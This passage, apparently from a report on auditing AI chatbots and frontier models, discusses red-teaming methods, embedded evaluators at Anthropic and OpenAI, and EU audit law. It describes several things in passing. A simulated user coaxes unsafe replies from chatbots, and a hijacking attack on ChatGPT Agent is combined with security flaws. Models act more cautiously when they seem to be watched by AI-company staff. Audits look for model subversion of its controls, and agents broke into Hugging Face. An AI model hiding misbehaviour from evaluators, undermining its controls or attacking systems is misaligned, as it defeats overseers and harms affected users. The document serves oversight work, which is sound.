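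Changing how randomly the model picks its words had no significant effect on accuracy in any of the eight combinations of model and benchmark tested. Changing how much the model reasons before answering had a significant effect in only one of eight. An outsider therefore can't rely on the available settings to make an API test substitute for a test of the product.

The cause of the gap is unclear. Wang and colleagues matched each product to the API model with the closest name and documentation, but companies generally don't reveal which version produced a reply on their websites, so some of the gap may come from comparing two different models. The paper's main text says every prompt began a new chat, but an appendix says later questions in the social-bias test included the earlier conversation. When the researchers reran that test on two systems with a new conversation for every question,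 the website scores hardly changed, so the earlier conversation probably doesn't explain the gap.

The cause matters more to a company that wants to fix the problem than to a customer, who gets the website's answers either way. A tester making a claim about the website should test the website itself, at least for a behaviour like sycophancy, where the two surfaces can differ so much.

### Testing a copy of the bot

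If a bot has no API and there are too many prompts to type by hand, a tester can build a copy by finding the bot's instructions and giving them to a model that the tester can query with a program. Testing the copy costs the operator nothing and can't create fake orders. The tester can also change one component at a time to see which one causes a fault, which is impossible with someone else's bot.

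Harvey and colleagues advise testing the real bot if there is enough time and money. Before relying on a copy, a tester should know which model the bot uses and what its instructions say, and find out whether the bot has safeguards that the copy lacks. They give the example of Khanmigo, a tutoring bot from the education non-profit Khan Academy. Its underlying model was public, and in October 2024 Khanmigo produced realistic-looking instructions when the researchers asked for them. But Khanmigo uses a calculator for arithmetic, so a copy without one would make mistakes that the real tutor doesn't.

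Harvey and colleagues built a copy of Amazon's chatbot Rufus to show how the method works, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and some instructions from the web that they couldn't verify. They admit that Rufus was a poor candidate for copying because Amazon built it on its own private model. They sent the copy 1,620 prompts and compared its replies with the real bot's where the prompts were the same. The replies matched more than 90% of the time in whether they expressed uncertainty, for example by asking for clarification.

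That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because two unrelated bots that were each unsure 5% of the time, at random, would also agree on about 90% of prompts (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). More encouragingly, the copy, like Rufus, did worse with the minoritised dialects. But the copy couldn't look up Amazon's products, so the researchers couldn't check whether its answers were correct, and testing it couldn't have revealed the mistake about the jacket.

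A copy of the shop's chatbot can miss errors that the real bot makes. If the real bot gives the wrong deadline because it reads an old page on the shop's website, a copy that doesn't read the page won't repeat the error. A copy would be more useful for testing whether a rude customer can talk the bot into ignoring its instructions, and the tester could check the results by sending a few of the same prompts to the real bot.

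### Using one model to test another

Some failures develop over a long conversation, and a list of separate questions won't reveal them. People can't hold thousands of long conversations with a bot, so researchers have begun to use a second model to play the user.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, used three models in each conversation. The first played a person with a psychiatric vulnerability, such as mania, and a particular aim, such as getting permission to do something risky. It adapted its messages to the replies of the second, the target model, and tried to draw out an unsafe reply. The conversation ended when the first model judged that it had succeeded, or after ten turns. The third model scored the target's replies for risk. Five vulnerabilities, six aims, nine target models and three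 repetitions of each combination made 810 conversations.

The risk scores rose as the conversations went on, fastest when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. The chatbots' behaviour was less worrying when simulated users without a vulnerability pursued the same six aims. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

The researchers asked 27 clinicians to rate a sample of exchanges. The judge model's scores correlated with a clinician's at 0.49, and two clinicians' scores correlated with each other at 0.41. The model was therefore about as reliable as another clinician, though neither was very reliable. Agreement was better for whole conversations, but the psychiatrist who rated those was one of the paper's authors.

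Models from Anthropic played both the user and the judge, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rated the safest of the nine models tested. To check for favouritism, the researchers tested Sonnet 4.5 again with OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet 4.5's average score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a ten-point scale, still lower than the next model's 3.0. The researchers say this rules out favouritism, but the 3.0 came from the audit run by Anthropic's models. GPT-5 would have to test all nine models to settle the question.

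The researchers used testing software called Petri to query models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, although the paper describes its targets as consumer chatbots. The conversations didn't pass through the public products' instructions, filters and memory. When Wang and colleagues compared websites with APIs, the largest average gap was in sycophancy, which is closely related to the behaviour under test, and the websites did about 12 points worse. The mental-health scores might therefore be too favourable to the products, or too harsh if a product has safeguards that the test left out.

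Testing agents can also influence the people who work with them. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, gave 71 people AI agents to help them try to make shopping assistants misbehave. One agent suggested attacks, another pointed out possible failures and a third drafted reports. The average success rate of attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and people tried a wider range of them. But the suggestions also shaped what people tried next, and people often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with little change. A mistake by the agent that looks for failures can therefore easily end up in the report as a human finding.

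Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who work on responsible AI. The interviewees wanted to know what an audit had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after fixing the fault. They also thought the testing agents themselves need to be maintained and evaluated.

Weilnhammer and colleagues did part of this evaluation by giving their judge conversations already known to be risky or safe, which it told apart almost perfectly. This doesn't test how well the simulated user finds problems. To test that, a tester could set up a bot with a deliberate fault and see how often the simulated user finds it. If it finds the fault in only six attempts out of ten, its failure to find one in the shop's bot is weak evidence that the bot has no such fault.

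### How many queries are enough

Suppose the tester wants to know how often the shop's bot reveals another customer's order. Let *p* be the probability that it does so in reply to any one query, and *n* the number of queries. If the queries are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the bot fails once in 1,000 replies on average, the tester has a 14% chance of seeing a failure with 150 queries, 63% with 1,000, and 95% with 3,000.

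The formula behind the earlier example, in which 300 correct answers put the error rate below 1%, works for any number of queries. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* is the value at which *n* clean replies would have only a 5% chance of occurring, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

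Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid overloading the companies' systems or setting off their bot detection. Showing that a chatbot fails less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 queries without a failure, or 60 hours at that rate.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean queries needed | Time at 150 queries per three hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 6 hours |
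| 0.1% | 3,000 | 60 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 600 hours, or 25 days |

A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%. Using ten accounts at once would cut the 60 hours to six, but the shop would still receive 3,000 messages.

The calculation assumes that each query provides new information. Suppose the 3,000 queries are 300 questions, each asked ten times. If the bot always gives the same reply to the same question, as Rufus did, the repeats add nothing and the upper bound is 1% instead of 0.1%. Usually the repeats add some information, and a standard correction divides the number of queries by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of times the tester asks each question and *ρ* is the correlation between the results. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 queries count as about 545 independent queries, and the upper bound is about 0.55%.

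Rewording a question slightly creates the same problem, though it's harder to notice. Harvey and colleagues' 36 prompts without a verb suggest a true error rate of roughly 53% to 82% if the prompts are independent. But many were versions of the same few questions, so the real uncertainty is greater. A tester who wants to put an upper limit on the rate of rare failures will generally learn more from new questions than from repeats, though the limit applies only to the kinds of question asked.

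The bot also has to stay the same throughout the test, but companies often change their products without telling testers. Meta AI and Perplexity dropped long-term memory while Jarin and colleagues were preparing to study it. If the shop's bot changes halfway through 3,000 clean queries, each version has passed only 1,500, so its upper bound is 0.2%. If it changes after 2,500, the version now in use has passed only 500, and its upper bound is 0.6%.

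A tester can watch for changes to the bot by asking it the same few questions every few hours. A sudden difference in the replies would suggest an update, but a small change could easily go unnoticed. If the tester detects a change, only the queries sent after it count towards the upper bound for the current bot.

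## Access by agreement: commissioned tests and evaluators inside AI companies

An operator that agrees to a test can remove many of the obstacles that an outsider with only a chat window faces. It can lift its limit on messages, show the tester the bot's instructions and promise not to change the bot until the test is over. In exchange, it usually decides what the tester may examine, and often what the tester may publish. Large AI developers have made similar agreements with the evaluators they admit to their offices, and most of the debate about those evaluators is over how much control the developer keeps.

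### How a commissioned test works

Suppose the shop hires a security firm to attack its chatbot. They first agree on the scope, meaning the systems, methods, volumes and dates the permission covers. The shop might allow attacks on the chatbot and its order-lookup tool during the first two weeks of March, with at most 5,000 messages a day and no attempt to overload the website. It puts this in a written authorisation, which also names the accounts the testers will use and someone they can phone if the site goes down. The shop can't give permission on behalf of the plugin vendor, the model developer or the hosting company, so a careful firm asks them too or checks that their terms allow the test.

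The shop can then give the firm test accounts on the live site, with invented customers and orders, or build a staging copy, which is a private duplicate of the website. Testing on a staging copy doesn't affect real customers but may miss faults in the live bot, so the firm should check its main findings on the live site.

After the attacks, the firm reports each fault with the steps that reproduce it, how often those steps worked and what harm the fault could cause. The shop repairs the faults and the firm tries the same attacks again. As with clean queries, the number of attempts needed depends on how often the fault used to appear. Five failed attempts in a row are reasonable evidence of a repair if an attack used to work half the time, but the firm needs 59 if it used to work one time in twenty. The firm should also try new wordings, because the shop may have blocked only the phrases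 in the report.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an agreed test of a real product. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and learned how the system was built. CAISI later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. Its experts first thought that OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

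### What clients buy

Several kinds of organisation do this work. The non-profits METR, SecureBio and Transluce examine large developers' models, and SecureBio concentrates on biological risks. Security firms such as Irregular test how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Consultancies such as Accenture sell testing alongside their other services. Bounty platforms let an operator invite many testers and pay them for each valid flaw they report.

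AI companies commission outsiders to review their testing methods as well as to test their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes examples of both. For GPT-5, outside teams ran their own tests on early versions of the model, some of them without the usual safety measures. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model itself to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked them to criticise the method. It changed the final procedure in response, and published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

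The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the view of the Forum's members, who are AI developers. They use outsiders to confirm their own test results, run different tests, or supply expertise they lack. The same services would be useful to the company that sells the shop its chatbot plugin.

| Service | What the tester would do for the plugin vendor | What the tester could miss |
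|---|---|---|
| Replication | Rerun the vendor's own tests and compare the scores | Faults that those tests don't cover |
| Methodology review | Check whether the test questions resemble what customers ask | Mistakes in how the vendor ran the tests |
| Holistic review | Check whether the evidence supports the claim that the bot is ready for customers | Differences between the documents and the working system |
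| Open-ended assessment | Design and run a new test | Anything outside the tester's own expertise |
| Adversarial testing | Try to talk the bot into a 90% discount | Attacks that the team doesn't think of |
| Supplementation | Lend the vendor a specialist, for instance in consumer law, to help write its tests | Errors in the vendor's conclusions, which the specialist isn't there to check |

The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and to prove that they can protect it. Developers have some grounds for caution. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an assessor looking for a problem the developer hasn't noticed can't say in advance which documents will reveal it. A minimum-access rule therefore works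 much better for replication than for open-ended assessment.

The Forum also says that a developer's own staff can carry out an open-ended assessment if they are independent enough of the teams that did the original work. Such an assessment may well be useful, but it isn't third-party.

### Payment and repeat business

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result. A fixed fee removes the most direct reason to please the client, but the assessor may still want to be hired again. For example, a firm that tests a shop's bot every year might rate a serious fault as moderate if the owner reacted badly to the last report.

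How much this matters depends on why the shop wants the report. If it wants a list of faults to repair, a flattering report wastes its money, so it has good reason to choose a harsh tester. If it wants a certificate to show its customers, a flattering report helps it, and the customers have no say in who does the testing.

METR does not charge fees. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, it is funded by donations, although it accepts access and free tokens (units of model use) from AI companies. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million, so it could probably keep operating if it fell out with any one developer. But donations can't buy access to a company's unreleased models. In its early years METR worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on informal pilots, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* already called for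 formal arrangements and commitments on access.

An investigation in the summer of 2026 gives some evidence that dependence on access affects even unpaid evaluators. Autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and METR and the non-profit Redwood Research went to OpenAI to find out why. Reuters reports that the work was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

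OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that their worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

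### The case for putting evaluators inside

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly and proposed embedded evaluators to check that they were doing so. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei promised these evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same.

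Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. In his view, an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. This is an exaggeration, but auditors do need someone to tell them which documents matter.

Chiodo nevertheless dislikes embedding auditors in companies. He says auditors who have a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays soon find themselves criticising friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators would probably help, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

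Embedding evaluators in a company may also affect how a model responds to them. In August 2026 Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company, though the effects were small on average. An evaluator using a company's internal tools might well look like an employee to the model, so some tests should use ordinary accounts.

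The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedding six days after Amodei's essay. It sets five minimum conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent of frontier developers, which must not own them, govern them or give them significant other business. No payment may depend on the findings.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and encourage them to explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
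- Evaluators should be free to talk to the company's board and to publish their findings and evidence. A company may redact only within a limited time and to protect critical interests, such as security and intellectual property.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that will continue after they reach one.
- Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. They should be able to talk to staff candidly and one-to-one.

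The condition on access is nearly the opposite of the Frontier Model Forum's minimum. A large consultancy could also find it hard to comply with the ban on other significant business, since it may want to sell an AI company's products or advise the company on something else.

### The dispute over publication

Evaluators had reason to ask for publication rights in writing. OpenAI's 2025 post includes extracts from its contracts with assessors, and one of these requires OpenAI's written approval before an assessor publishes anything. The contracts also treat as confidential the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself. An assessor under such a contract would need permission even to tell readers what restrictions it had accepted. (Another extract is looser, and lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on models that the public can use.)

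In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both seemed to promise evaluators more freedom to publish. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the people said the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time.

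Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators already known to it controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, and that it reserved a right of approval only over reports from new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that it redacts confidential information but lets evaluators disclose major redactions. This is a change from the contract extracts OpenAI had published a year earlier.

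The two sides can't settle the dispute just by agreeing to keep trade secrets confidential, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. If a developer has found a cheaper way to train its models, for example, its rivals would want to know the method, and an evaluator would need to know it to judge how fast the models will improve.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR what it called employee-like access. According to Reuters, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Excluding customer data fits the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, but excluding model architecture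 seems to go further than they allow.

Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. If staff do so, METR would have much of the access to people that Chiodo calls for.

METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

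| Level | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More internal information | Their findings, without approval; Anthropic may redact, and evaluators may challenge the redactions in public |
| Third (METR) | Most of what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Much the same as at the second level |

SecureBio, at the first level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. That gives SecureBio a chance to prove itself, but Anthropic will make the decision after reading SecureBio's review of its own report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

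Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He argued that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also work for a regulator, so a bank can't dismiss them, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

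### What METR could publish about Anthropic

Three weeks later METR published the results of another project at Anthropic, which gives some idea of how redaction works in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work. They studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews.

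METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still can't check METR's reasoning. This matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and it is harder to trust an evaluator's judgement about ambiguous data than its report of a plain fact.

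Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also show other companies how to speed up, which would make the risks worse. The argument is serious, but a company could use it to withhold almost any evidence about its rate of progress, and an outsider can't tell how much of the decision was commercial. McCandlish added that the project had begun well before evaluators were embedded and was separate from that arrangement, so the terms of 15 October have not yet had a comparable test.

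METR's access revealed details that readers could not have found in Anthropic's public documents. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the same report, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

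METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. About six months earlier, METR had worked mainly from documents, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It had seen five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

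### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. OpenAI had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own task and terms. The work focuses on models during training and internal use, so the shop will learn little from it about the bot on its website.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them. Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal any attempt.

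METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and can choose what to prioritise within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a separate test of the monitors.

Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, and access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. Transluce can ask for more and will publicly report any refusal by OpenAI.

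Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them, and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that its client might buy is in an odd position to audit that client. Goodfire's work seems closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation.

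OpenAI controls who takes part on both sides. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each member of its team, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will be able to speak only to employees OpenAI has selected, though Apollo may suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

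Apollo's publication terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, treat documents and conversations differently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding looks bad. If information is redacted, Apollo can explain how that affects what readers can conclude. Apollo can't publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

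Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in August. Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against careless remarks and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that an evaluator can hear only on site.

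| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk teams, without customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, data and records for each agreed task |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information freely | Apollo can speak to employees OpenAI selects |
| Duration | Under way by 15 October 2026 | Apollo has four months and Transluce six weeks |
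| Funding | METR takes no fee | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing and provides its workspace |
| Control over publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Apollo and Transluce reach their own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask for redactions; Apollo needs attestation or independent proof for what employees say; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

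Transluce's contract is stricter on publication than Anthropic's terms for METR, because it bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, however important the results are. But Transluce will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take complaints about access or redactions to that committee, which partly meets the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on boards. If Transluce found something serious in an internal-only model, the public would have to rely on the committee to act on it.

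### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

Critics quickly pointed out that these were not the terms Altman had promised in September. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors, considered their investigations valuable, and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. But he concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI instead linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord on AI safety. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company might be retreating from the stronger pledge.

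Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate, and had given them very different amounts of time and access. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.)

Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which relays NPR reporting, cites Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. Von Arx said that assessors can have substantive conversations only with employees on an approved list, and can't read internal Slack messages, where staff might mention a problem informally. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who had been the technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face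 attack, also criticized the company, saying it was treating auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks.

OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluations. The company said it expects to deepen these relationships over time, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things assessors learn informally.

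The critics are right on the narrow question. Transluce itself said in its announcement that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The lack of an industry standard is a weak excuse, because Altman had set the standard himself and the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier.

Transluce can probably judge the quality of a set of tests without reading OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's claim that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use is harder to check under the access restrictions, because an employee who has seen something odd may not be on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details.

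## Access required by law

OpenAI could choose its assessors and narrow the work METR had proposed because no law required it to give anyone access. A legal duty takes some of these decisions away from the company, but rarely all of them. Most laws that require an audit still let the company choose and pay the auditor.

| Law, and whom it covers | Applies from | Who chooses the tester | Who sees the results | Maximum penalty |
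|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | The European Commission | The Commission, and the developer before any fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Digital Services Act: yearly audits of very large platforms | 2023 | The platform | Regulators, and the public with redactions | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Digital Services Act: researchers' access to those platforms' data | October 2025 for non-public data | Researchers apply and a national regulator decides | The public, free of charge | 6% of worldwide turnover |
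| Illinois SB 315: large AI developers | 1 January 2028 for audits | The developer | State officials; the public gets a summary and a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| New York City Local Law 144: employers that use hiring software | July 2023 | The employer | The public gets a summary | $500, then $1,500 for each later violation |

### The European Commission's power to test models

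Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. This power applies from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can use it for two purposes, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can check whether a developer is complying with the Act when the information it has already requested isn't enough. It can also investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

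Before testing a model, the AI Office must consult a board of representatives from the member states. It may then talk to the developer about the developer's own tests and safeguards. If the Office still wants to test the model, the Commission sends a request for access that gives the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) details the access that the Commission can request, and has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can ask for an API, source code, the model's weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state during a conversation. Access can include everything the developer's employees have, if that suits the purpose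 of the evaluation. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed so that message limits don't delay the test.

The regulation lets the Commission make the developer switch off logging that would record the evaluators' work, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the test require. The Commission can therefore put the privacy of the tests ahead of preventing theft when the two conflict. To reduce the risk of theft, it must check outside experts' security arrangements before appointing them.

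The Commission may appoint those experts from the scientific panel, through an open call, or under the EU's procurement rules. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto. When judging independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership and staff, and any contract with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. A ban on experts with these contracts would have excluded much of the small field of experienced evaluators, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, which all have agreements with developers.

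An expert working for the Commission could see more than METR sees at Anthropic, because source code and weights reveal a model's architecture. But the expert must not disclose confidential information, and the regulation gives experts no right to publish their findings.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence already points to an infringement. The developer has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. The Commission decides when to use these powers, and Article 92 doesn't require it to test any particular model or to test regularly.

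### Which authority can examine a deployed bot

Article 92 covers models, while the rules for deployed systems depend on who made them. The EU amended Article 75 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), which has been in force since 27 July. The European Commission's *Article 75* page gives the current text. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It also supervises AI systems that are part of the very large platforms and search engines covered by the Digital Services Act.

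A small shop's bot that runs on another company's model falls outside both groups, so national authorities supervise it. If an authority is investigating a system that the Act classes as high-risk, such as one that screens job applicants, and can't get the information it needs about the underlying model, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office then has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant. A bot that answers questions about returns would not normally be high-risk, so an authority investigating the shop couldn't use this procedure.

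Under the AI Act, the makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems may check their own compliance, as Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) point out in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*. Where the Act requires an outside assessment and the AI Office is responsible, the Commission assigns the work to an approved body and the maker pays that body. Other audit laws could copy this arrangement, which prevents the maker from choosing a lenient assessor.

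### Platform audits and researchers' access to data

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, the companies that run these services must undergo an independent audit every year, give the auditors access to data and premises, and answer their questions. A company that receives a negative verdict has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify doing something else.

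The company chooses the auditing firm and may keep the same one for up to ten years. Hartmann and colleagues warn of "audit capture", in which large companies use their market power over the firms they hire. The ten-year limit seems unlikely to prevent this, because a firm could spend nine years trying to keep a valuable client.

Article 40 instead gives access to people the platform didn't hire. A researcher applies to a national regulator for "vetted researcher" status, which covers a single project. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, need the data for a study of systemic risks, and publish the results free of charge. The platform must then provide the data, though it can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets. A separate rule lets a wider group, including researchers at non-profit bodies,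 use data that is public on the platform.

Article 40 covers a stand-alone chatbot only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. The amended Article 75 allows for this, since it mentions AI systems that "constitute" such a service as well as those built into one. A researcher studying an assistant inside a designated social network could therefore reasonably request data about it. Article 40 doesn't cover the shop's bot, which is far too small to be designated.

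Article 40 also gives researchers access to data but no right to run experiments. Researchers might learn from logs how often an assistant gave people bad medical advice, but they would need some other permission to send it 3,000 prompts.

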